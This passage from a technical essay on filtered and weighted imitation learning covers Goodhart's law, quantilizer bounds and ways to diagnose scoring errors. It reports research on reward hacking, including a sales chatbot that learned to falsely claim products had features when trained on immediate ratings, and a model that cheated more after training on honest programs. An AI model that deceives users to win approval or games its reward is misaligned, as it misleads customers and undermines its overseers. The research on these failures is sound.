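- −1 if the product lacks the required feature.
- The lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product is suitable.

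Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, and the rater sees whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model also served as the rater. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
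|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked when it was trained on immediate feedback, but learned to say that no product had them when it was trained on simulated outcomes. Training still helped when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, with a true utility of 0.12, although its simulations were less accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation don't reward the chatbot for lying, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

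They then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, who interacted with pre-written answers from one version or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

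The regret rate comes from buyers' choices to keep or return the product. Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so those ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. Liang and colleagues did not use weighted imitation, but a developer who filtered sales conversations by immediate ratings would probably also train a model to make false claims.

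These results are compatible with Baron and Hershey's argument because the third premise is false in the shop case. The chatbot usually knew whether the television had 8K resolution and the customer did not, so the outcome revealed a fact about the advice. Good days on the shortcut reveal no such fact, since neither the courier nor the rater could have known about the traffic.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater's comparisons approach those of someone who sees the whole future as the rater sees more of what follows. The proof concerns the rewards that followed in the particular runs compared, so seeing more of a run does not remove the effect of luck. A rater who saw the full result of a lucky shortcut would still prefer the shortcut to the motorway.

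A simulator can generate many outcomes of the same decision, so raters can learn from outcomes without relying on a single lucky or unlucky one. RLHS is meant to average over simulated futures, but each rating in its experiments followed a single simulated outcome. The courier firm could show raters ten simulated deliveries for each route, so they would see both the shortcut's appeal and its usual result. The simulator would need accurate odds, and its errors would affect every rating of the route. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

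## Goodhart's law when a score selects whom to copy

Luck, critic errors and biased ratings all weaken the link between scores and quality, and selecting the highest scores can weaken it further. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator accepts only cases that score above a threshold, as a top-percentile filter does.

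### The four forms

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the score. When a team selects operators by their scores on one run each, those operators are better than average, but by less than the team would estimate from the scores alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects the estimate. Shrinkage also corrects it.

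In *extremal* Goodhart, a score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Suppose a firm scores couriers by speed. Among those who take 20 to 40 minutes, the faster ones know the streets better, but the few who take 12 minutes run red lights. A filter that keeps the fastest half selects mostly for knowledge of the streets, while one that keeps the fastest 1 per cent selects for running red lights.

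*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator's own action changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who builds so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. Copying can have the same effect. Three couriers may get real, repeatable fast times by using a quiet side street, but a policy that copies them with 1,000 vans will jam the street.

Gao and colleagues use the term "causal Goodhart" more broadly than Manheim and Garrabrant. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, because selecting from existing records does not change how those records were produced. Deploying the trained policy does change the world, so weighted imitation can produce causal Goodhart effects even under their narrower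 definition.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own, who respond to the score or exploit it.

### Demonstrators who learn how they are scored

Suppose the courier firm announces a bonus for every 100-point delivery. The motorway never earns 100 points, so couriers have a reason to switch to the shortcut. If the shortcut's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average delivery falls from 52 points to 45.6. Plain cloning of the new records also does worse, because the bonus has changed the behaviour policy being copied. If only deliveries above 20 points are cloned, the resulting policy's average falls from 56.3 points with the old records to 48.3 with the new ones.

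Nobody in this example cheats, but robot operators who know the scoring rule could do so by starting with the object close to its target, deleting their failed attempts, or opening whichever drawer the success detector accepts. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to incentives "cobra effects", after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

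Adversarial effects don't require an incentive from the firm. Suppose a toll-road company wants automated couriers to use its road, and contributes recordings of trips to a public dataset. Half of the recordings are of trips on the toll road, the same share as in other contributors' recordings. But the company chose toll-road trips from days with light traffic and other trips from days with heavy traffic. An engineer who checks how often each road appears will find nothing unusual, yet a filter on returns will keep mostly toll-road trips.

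When people know how they are scored, their response can also improve the data. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, 2024) distinguishes people who respond to a scoring system by improving from those who only manipulate the features it measures. If the firm paid its bonus on each courier's average over many deliveries, the couriers would do best by switching to the motorway, and their records would become better examples to copy.

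### Errors that fit no form neatly

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes the error in the courier example more usefully than the regressional or extremal categories do. When scores are noisy, repeatedly keeping the top percentage optimises a quantile of the outcomes instead of their average. The error resembles regressional Goodhart because chance inflates the scores of the lucky shortcuts. But in the simple regressional model a stricter filter still selects better behaviour on average, whereas the couriers' strictest filter selects only the worse route. The error isn't clearly extremal either, because a 100-point delivery is an ordinary shortcut on a good day.

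When a traffic report is not recorded, the learner takes the shortcut without the information that made it a good choice. This failure resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, but plain cloning makes the same mistake without using any score.

### The claim that copying people is safe

Weighted imitation seems to avoid the worst Goodhart effects because it copies only what somebody has already done. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) lists this restriction as a safety benefit of its method, useful when engineers know that the recorded behaviour is safe but don't know whether other behaviour is.

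The argument assumes that harmful behaviour is rare in the data, that the filter is mild, and that the learner reproduces the filtered data. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the mathematics behind the second assumption in a paper on "quantilizers". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies the idea to human demonstrations, where it amounts to a top-percentile filter that keeps a fraction q of the data.

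The filter can at most keep every record of an action a. Those records were a share π₀(a) of the full dataset, and the kept dataset is q times as large, so

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the average harm that the action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over the actions gives

average harm after filtering ≤ (average harm in the data)/q.

If one run in 1,000 damages a parcel, the rate among the kept runs can rise to at most 1 in 100 when the team keeps the top 10 per cent by score, and to at most 1 in 10 when it keeps the top 1 per cent. If it keeps only the top 0.1 per cent, every kept run could be one that damaged a parcel. These limits hold whatever the score measures and however its errors behave.

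Other weight functions have a similar limit, the largest weight divided by the average weight. Weights between 1 and 20 can therefore multiply harm by at most 20. Exponential weights without a cap have no fixed limit.

### Where the premises fail

Harm must be measured without subtracting benefits. Suppose the score omits effects that are good in some runs, bad in others, and average zero over the dataset. If no run has an unmeasured benefit above 1 and the filter keeps 10 per cent of runs, the discarded runs could average +1 and the kept runs −9. Carey proves the general version of this result. If unmeasured benefits have no upper limit, only imitating all the demonstrations, without filtering, has a guarantee.

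The bound also applies to whatever unit the filter selects. It limits the harm per run if a team filters whole runs, but if the team filters actions separately in each state, it limits the harm per decision, and the effects can multiply over a run. When the filter keeps the best half of the actions at every step, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common.

The learner may also fail to reproduce the filtered data. It can end up in states that the kept runs avoided, such as the robot's ditch. It can also generalise badly, as GPT-4o-mini did when it cheated more often after training on honest programs.

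Finally, the bound treats the harm from an action as fixed. That assumption fails in the side street example, where taking the street did no harm when three couriers did it but caused a jam when the whole fleet did.

### The bound for quantile-filtered imitation

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a critic to filter individual actions. For each recorded state, they sample 100 actions from a clone of the demonstrators and set a threshold that only a fraction q of the samples exceed in estimated quality. They keep the recorded action if the critic's estimate of its quality is above the threshold, then train a clone on the actions they kept. Because the threshold depends on the state, good actions in difficult situations can pass.

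The method relies on the critic being accurate for the actions it keeps. Let ε be the critic's mean squared error over all recorded actions. Squared error is never negative, so it can replace harm in the quantilizer bound. The mean squared error over the kept actions is then at most ε/q, and the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error, grows by at most a factor of √(1/q).

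| Share kept | Largest growth in average harm | Largest growth in root-mean-square critic error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10 times |

This is one part of a longer bound on how much the policy improves. The other parts cover imitation errors, which grow as the filter leaves less data, and the new states that a changed policy visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the top 10 per cent kept, the new-state term alone subtracts about 178 times the largest advantage of any action. The estimated gain from one decision will rarely exceed one such advantage, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement at these settings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say the bound is probably much too pessimistic about new states. In their tests, the method scored higher than one round of exponential weighting on nine of 12 locomotion datasets,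 mostly by small margins.

### When the worst cases are close

Both limits are worst cases because they assume that all the harm, or all the critic's error, is in the kept records. If harm is unrelated to the score, filtering doesn't change the rate of harm.

Suppose a critic is exactly right about 90 per cent of actions and overrates the other 10 per cent by 10 points. If the overrated actions fill the top 10 per cent of scores, the root-mean-square error rises from 3.2 points across all actions to 10 points in that group, the largest increase possible when selecting 10 per cent. The error grows much less if errors are independent and Gaussian. For the operators whose scores have a reliability of one quarter, it is then 1.6 times as large in the top 10 per cent as overall, and 2.4 times as large in the top 1 per cent.

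A filter comes close to the worst case when the same feature causes both the harm and the high score. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the share of wrong-drawer failures was 4.7 times as high among the 16 top-scoring attempts as among all attempts. The maximum possible was 5.8 times, which would have meant that all 16 were wrong-drawer failures.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors are unrelated to quality, a strict filter can fail if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The Gaussian distribution has a light tail.

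Suppose half of the demonstrators have a quality of 1 and half a quality of 0. The table compares Gaussian errors with errors that follow a power law, in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Both kinds have a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Share kept | From better demonstrators, Gaussian errors | From better demonstrators, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 69% | 89% |
| 8% | 91% | 77% |
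| 1.2% | 97% | 66% |
| 0.12% | 99% | 58% |

The last row uses a cutoff of 10 for the power law. A better demonstrator needs an error above 9 to pass, which has a 1 in 729 chance, and a worse one needs an error above 10, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence of quality. Under a Gaussian distribution, needing one more point of error makes passing far less likely.

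Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of examples above the threshold falls back to the average of all examples as the threshold rises. A learner then gains nothing over plain cloning and has far less data. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, a strict enough threshold can raise average quality to any level.

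The point at which filtering becomes too strict depends on the distributions. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rough rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the records, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Under this rule, a team would keep at least about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14 per cent at 0.99. The rule can be too cautious. Following it in the power-law example would mean not filtering at all, although keeping 56 per cent of the records works well.

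In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit. As n grows, the average quality of the selected samples approaches the maximum if errors are Gaussian, levels off if their tails are exponential, and returns to the unselected average if their tails are heavier. If Gaussian errors are larger at some quality levels than at others, the selected quality approaches the level with the largest errors, even if that level is below average. The careful and reckless demonstrators are an example of this reversal.

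Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when such a reversal begins. If correct answers have a higher mean score but wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up at roughly

n = exp((difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that is about 3,000 answers. If the larger standard deviation is 2, it is about seven.

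Quality can fall much further when the score's errors depend on it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which large errors occur mostly at low quality, and selection drives quality to its minimum. It also describes a "benign" case with Gaussian errors, where the correlation between score and quality vanishes among the selected items while their quality keeps rising. A weak correlation among the top demonstrations therefore doesn't by itself show that a filter is too strict.

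Evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring about heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found roughly Gaussian scores in most of their samples. They suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality. In Gui and colleagues' tests on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, strict selection rarely reduced accuracy, and all the failures were in code generation. But each question had only 32 answers, so these tests provide little evidence about much stricter filters.

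Observed returns can have heavy-tailed errors, for example when the demonstrators are financial traders, but success labels and ratings out of 10 can't, because they have fixed limits. Exponential weights are especially vulnerable, because the average of exp(error/T) is infinite for a heavy-tailed error at any temperature. One record can then get nearly all the weight in its state, however many records the team collects. Capping the returns prevents this, but as Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading program trained on capped profits isn't rewarded for making gains or avoiding losses beyond the caps.

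### What a mild filter gives up

Limiting how much a filter can change the policy also limits how much it can help. An excellent action that demonstrators take once in 1,000 decisions can rise to at most 1 in 100 when the team keeps the top 10 per cent. Among the operators, a team that keeps the top half instead of the top 10 per cent gives up more than half of the gain in quality.

Carey's experiments give this objection some support. In one task, a one-legged hopper had to move forward, but the proxy reward measured how far it leaned. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Copying the 1 per cent of human demonstrations that leaned furthest worked much better than copying all of them, while milder filters hardly helped. In a driving task and a pinball game, the filtered policies did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Of the three tasks, only pinball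 met the conditions for the guarantee, which limits losses but doesn't promise an improvement over imitation.

One reply is that stricter selection brings diminishing gains, while the possible harm grows in proportion to the number of answers compared. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when quality is Gaussian, even perfect selection of the best of N answers gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The actual gains are about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000, while harm can grow at most 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

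This favours mild filters when rare harm is serious, but it doesn't determine how mild they should be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can still improve on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a related result it calls "Goldilocks' law". This shows that a useful limit exists, but not where it is. Gui and colleagues choose the limit from data instead. They use half of a set of labelled answers to set a maximum n and the other half to check whether it helps, so they restrict selection only where they find a problem.

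A team can also reduce the harm before filtering. Removing half of the damaging runs by hand halves the bound on harm at every level of strictness, so the team can keep half as much of the data for the same worst case. Splitting a strict filter into two milder rounds doesn't improve the worst case. Two rounds that each keep 10 per cent, with fresh recordings from the new policy in between, can multiply harm by 100, as can a single round that keeps 1 per cent. The second round is safer only if somebody first removes the harmful runs from the new recordings.

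## Telling the sources of error apart

When weighted imitation does worse than expected, engineers need to know which kind of error the scores contain, because the remedies differ. For example, collecting more records can improve an inaccurate critic but won't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

In the table, repeating an action means taking it again from the same state and scoring the new run in the usual way. A held-out score is a second score for the same recording, from a critic or rater that was not used to select that recording.

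| Source of error | Does more data remove it? | Does repeating the action reveal it? | Does a held-out score reveal it? | What corrects it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck under convex weights | No | Yes | No | Averaging returns before weighting |
| Ranking noise | Only more scores per recording | Yes | Yes | Averaging scores, or shrinkage |
| Critic error | Only if the data cover the misjudged actions | Yes | Only the random part | Observed returns for those actions |
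| Wrong reward | No | No | Only if it measures something different | A better reward, checked against true outcomes |
| Outcome-biased rating | No | Yes | Only if the rater hasn't seen the result | Rating before the result |

Convex weights favour actions with variable returns, even with unlimited records. The shortcut earns 100 points on some days and 20 on others, so repeating it reveals that a 100-point result was lucky. Rechecking the recording of that result doesn't reveal this, because the score is still 100. Averaging each action's returns before computing the weights removes the advantage that variable actions get.

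Ranking noise means random scoring errors, such as those caused by one rater's generous mood. A larger pool of recordings contains more of these errors, so only scoring each recording more times reduces them. The noise makes scores vary when an action is repeated, but so does luck. Held-out scores, which were not used to filter the recordings, isolate the noise. For recordings that passed the filter, they are lower on average than the original scores, and the size of the drop shows how much to shrink the original scores.

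Repeating an action in the same situation reveals a critic error if the average return differs from the critic's estimate. A second critic won't share the first one's random errors, but it may share errors caused by the same design or the same gaps in the data. New records help where the critic lacked examples, but they don't correct errors that arise because the critic's model is too simple to fit the data. The returns observed for misjudged actions can replace the critic's estimates or be used to retrain it.

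A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer will accept it in new records and in repeats. A held-out score from the same kind of model will probably agree, while a simulator's record of which drawer moved will not. Designers need that independent record to check a corrected reward too. (Random label flips are easier to find, because labelling the same run twice exposes them.)

More ratings from people who know the result make the average more precise but don't remove outcome bias. Repeating the same decision reveals the bias, because the ratings rise and fall with the result. Raters who haven't seen the result give scores without this bias, so blind ratings can be used both to detect it and to avoid it.

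### Repeating runs and splitting the variance

A single study can measure both luck and rater noise. Engineers choose some recorded actions, return the robot to the state where each one occurred, and repeat each action ten times. A clone of the demonstrators finishes every run, because quality assumes the behaviour policy afterwards. Two people then rate each run independently, and

score = quality of the action + luck in the run + the rater's error.

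Suppose the variances of these parts are 1.0, 2.5 and 0.5. The engineers can recover them in three steps:

1. Two ratings of the same run differ only because of rater error, so their variance is 0.5.
2. The average ratings of different runs of one action have a variance of 2.5 + 0.5/2 = 2.75. Subtracting the remaining rater error, 0.25, leaves 2.5 for luck.
3. The averages for different actions in the same state have a variance of 1.0 + 2.75/10 = 1.275. Subtracting 0.275 leaves 1.0 for quality.

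One run with one rating therefore has a reliability of 1.0/(1.0 + 2.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. For the average of ten runs, each rated by a different person, the reliability is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.77. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k measurements of reliability ρ, also gives 0.77.

The split also shows how much it helps to repeat runs or ratings. Ten ratings of a single run would raise reliability only to 0.28, because they would all reflect the same luck. If one person rated all ten runs and always favoured the same actions, reliability would be 0.57.

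*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a similar case with simulated ratings of language learners' writing by AI models. Repeated ratings with the same model and prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of one rating was only 0.74 when Kishore also counted disagreement between models and between prompts as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

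These figures depend on what the study compares, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out for AI benchmarks. If the variance in the actions' quality were 0.01 instead of 1.0, the engineers would need 1,000 separately rated runs per action to reach 0.77.

Simulators can repeat a situation many times, but even that may not be enough. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a firefighting simulator that can restore any moment and replay it with a different action. In one test, 256 replays per action were too few to rank the actions.

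Replaying the alternatives with the same random events can reduce the noise. When Moghaddasi used independent events instead, the variance of an action's measured one-step effect was 934 times larger. Sharing events helps only when they affect the alternatives in similar ways, so it would not help the courier firm, where traffic affects only the shortcut.

Engineers can also concentrate on states where the action matters most. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a small disturbance to an action could reduce the chance of success. On a hammering task, this estimate peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A study limited to such states would measure reliability only there.

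### Errors that every score shares

The variance study cannot separate an action's quality from an error that is the same for that action in every run and with every rater. Suppose all the raters watch from a camera angle that makes some weak grips look firm. If true quality has a variance of 0.6 and this shared error adds 0.4, the study will give a quality variance of 1.0 and a reliability of 1.0/1.3 = 0.77. The true reliability is 0.6/1.3 = 0.46.

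Kishore built such an error into the simulated ratings by making the AI models score longer answers higher. The averaged AI scores still correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, and none of the reliability or agreement checks detected the problem. Kishore found it by comparing the difference between AI and human scores with answer length. Relative to the human scores, the AI scores rose by 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation of length. This check requires a second measure without the same bias and a guess about which feature to examine.

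### Comparing a critic with returns in the same state

The repeated runs can also test a critic. Engineers plot each action's observed average return against the critic's estimate, after subtracting each quantity's average over the actions in that state. An accurate critic gives a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.2 means the critic exaggerates differences between actions fivefold, and a negative slope means it tends to rank the actions backwards.

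Luck in the new returns scatters the points but doesn't change the expected slope, as long as the critic did not train on those returns. If engineers instead plot new average returns against old single returns, luck alone would give a slope of 1/(1.0 + 2.5) = 0.29 in the example. A wrong reward leaves the slope of returns against the critic's estimates at 1 if the critic has learned that reward accurately, because both contain the same error.

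Subtracting each state's average is essential. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a critic can predict success well by distinguishing easy states from hard ones, even if it can't choose the better action in either. The paper's checks on recorded data did not identify a best critic for threading a nut. On the robot, each of three candidates succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts.

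In Moghaddasi's results, four critics predicted the team's return with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but the advantages they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 42 times as large as the replays indicated. These critics learned while the agents collected new data, so the figures may not apply to critics trained on fixed recordings.

A critic that ranks actions poorly can still be useful. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a critic compared the states that followed different candidate actions. It ordered only 57 per cent of 195 pairs correctly, but 71 per cent of the quarter with the largest estimated differences. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate gave a success rate of 70.4 per cent, compared with 56.9 per cent for a majority vote.

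When two actions are nearly tied, noise determines which one appears better, and this can make such a test look worse than it is. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts only pairs whose average returns differ significantly.

### Tightening the filter

Another test is to train policies on the top 100, 50, 25, 10 and 1 per cent of the data by score, then measure their true performance without using the score. Each policy should train on the same number of records, because otherwise performance may fall at the smaller percentages only for lack of data.

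| Source of error | Expected true performance as the filter tightens |
|---|---|
| Luck, with riskier actions worse on average | Rises at first, then falls, possibly below plain cloning |
| Equal Gaussian ranking noise | Keeps rising, but by less than the average score |
| Critic error | Falls once overrated actions dominate the kept data |
| Wrong reward | Rises while the reward tracks the aim, then may level off or fall as measured reward rises |
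| Outcome-biased rating | Falls if credit for good results lifts worse actions above better ones |

Several errors can produce the same fall in performance as selection gets stricter, and some produce no fall. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score cannot make stricter selection harmful. To identify a cause, engineers can change the scoring method and repeat the test. If performance stops falling when they replace single returns with averages, luck was probably responsible. If it stops falling when they use ratings from people who can't see the outcomes, outcome bias is more likely.

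Tang and colleagues ran a similar test by lowering the temperature. With advantages rescaled between 0 and 1, the success rate stayed between about 58.5 and 61.5 per cent. With unscaled advantages, it rose from about 46.5 to 48.5 per cent, then fell to 37 per cent at the lowest temperature. Critic errors could explain the fall, but so could a few records receiving most of the weight.

The curve can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model during reinforcement learning, where further training is comparable to a stricter filter. Between steps 15 and 45, measured reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent.

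Training a policy at every setting takes a lot of compute. Gui and colleagues instead plot true quality against score rank for a labelled sample. The curve's average height over the top tenth of ranks predicts the quality of the data that a 10 per cent filter would keep. It does not predict how well a policy trained on those data will handle new states.

### One symptom with two possible causes

Suppose a robot is meant to open the middle drawer, but tightening the filter makes it open the upper drawer more often. The critic gives the movement towards the upper drawer a 0.8 chance of success. Either the critic's estimate is wrong, or the critic has correctly learned a reward that counts opening the upper drawer as a success.

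Engineers can separate these explanations by repeating the movement 50 times from the same state. They record both the reward model's label and which drawer actually opened, then calculate

estimate − true quality = (estimate − average label) + (average label − true quality).

Suppose the upper drawer opens every time, so true quality is 0. If the reward model labels no runs as successes, the whole error of 0.8 comes from the critic. If it labels 40 runs as successes, the average label is also 0.8, and the whole error comes from the reward model. If it labels 15 runs as successes, the average label is 0.3, so the reward model accounts for 0.3 of the error and the critic for the other 0.5.

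Adding the 50 labelled runs to the critic's training data would help in the first case, but in the second it would give the critic more evidence for the wrong answer.

### Records that nobody can repeat

Engineers can't recreate the exact situation in most human records. They can ask several people to rate each recording, showing the result to only some of them, to measure rater noise and outcome bias. But each recording contains only one run, so the ratings can't separate the action's quality from luck. In the earlier example, the raters' scores would correlate at 3.5/4 = 0.875, although their reliability as a measure of the action's quality is only 0.25.

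Records of different people taking the same action in similar states can serve as approximate repeats. They are misleading if the people acted on information missing from the records, such as a traffic report.

Recorded outcomes can also correct a critic's prediction for a new policy. Bastani and colleagues describe a method that adds the critic's average errors on matching records, weighted by the inverse of the probability of each recorded choice. Suppose a critic values the shortcut at 100 points, and the courier firm wants to evaluate a policy that always takes it. Half of the records are shortcuts, so each counts double, and their returns average 56 points below the estimate. The corrected value is

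100 + 0.5 × 2 × (−56) = 44.

This estimate is unbiased even with a poor critic, if the firm knows the probability of each courier's choice and chose the policy using other records. Engineers usually have to estimate those probabilities for human demonstrators, and missing information can make the estimates wrong. Long runs are also difficult because a policy rarely matches every recorded choice. If it matches each of ten choices with probability one half, it matches all ten in only about one run in 1,024.

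Estimates that rely on a critic alone avoid this shortage of matches but bring back the critic's errors. Ankile and colleagues used one such method to score 16 past robot policies, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with measured success. The method rated critic-guided policies higher in several comparisons where the policies performed almost equally in robot trials.

The size of the policy change shows whether the scores had an effect, but not whether that effect was good. Engineers can still use the filter-tightening test and the wrong-reward control if the new policy can safely run in new situations, since neither requires them to recreate an old situation.
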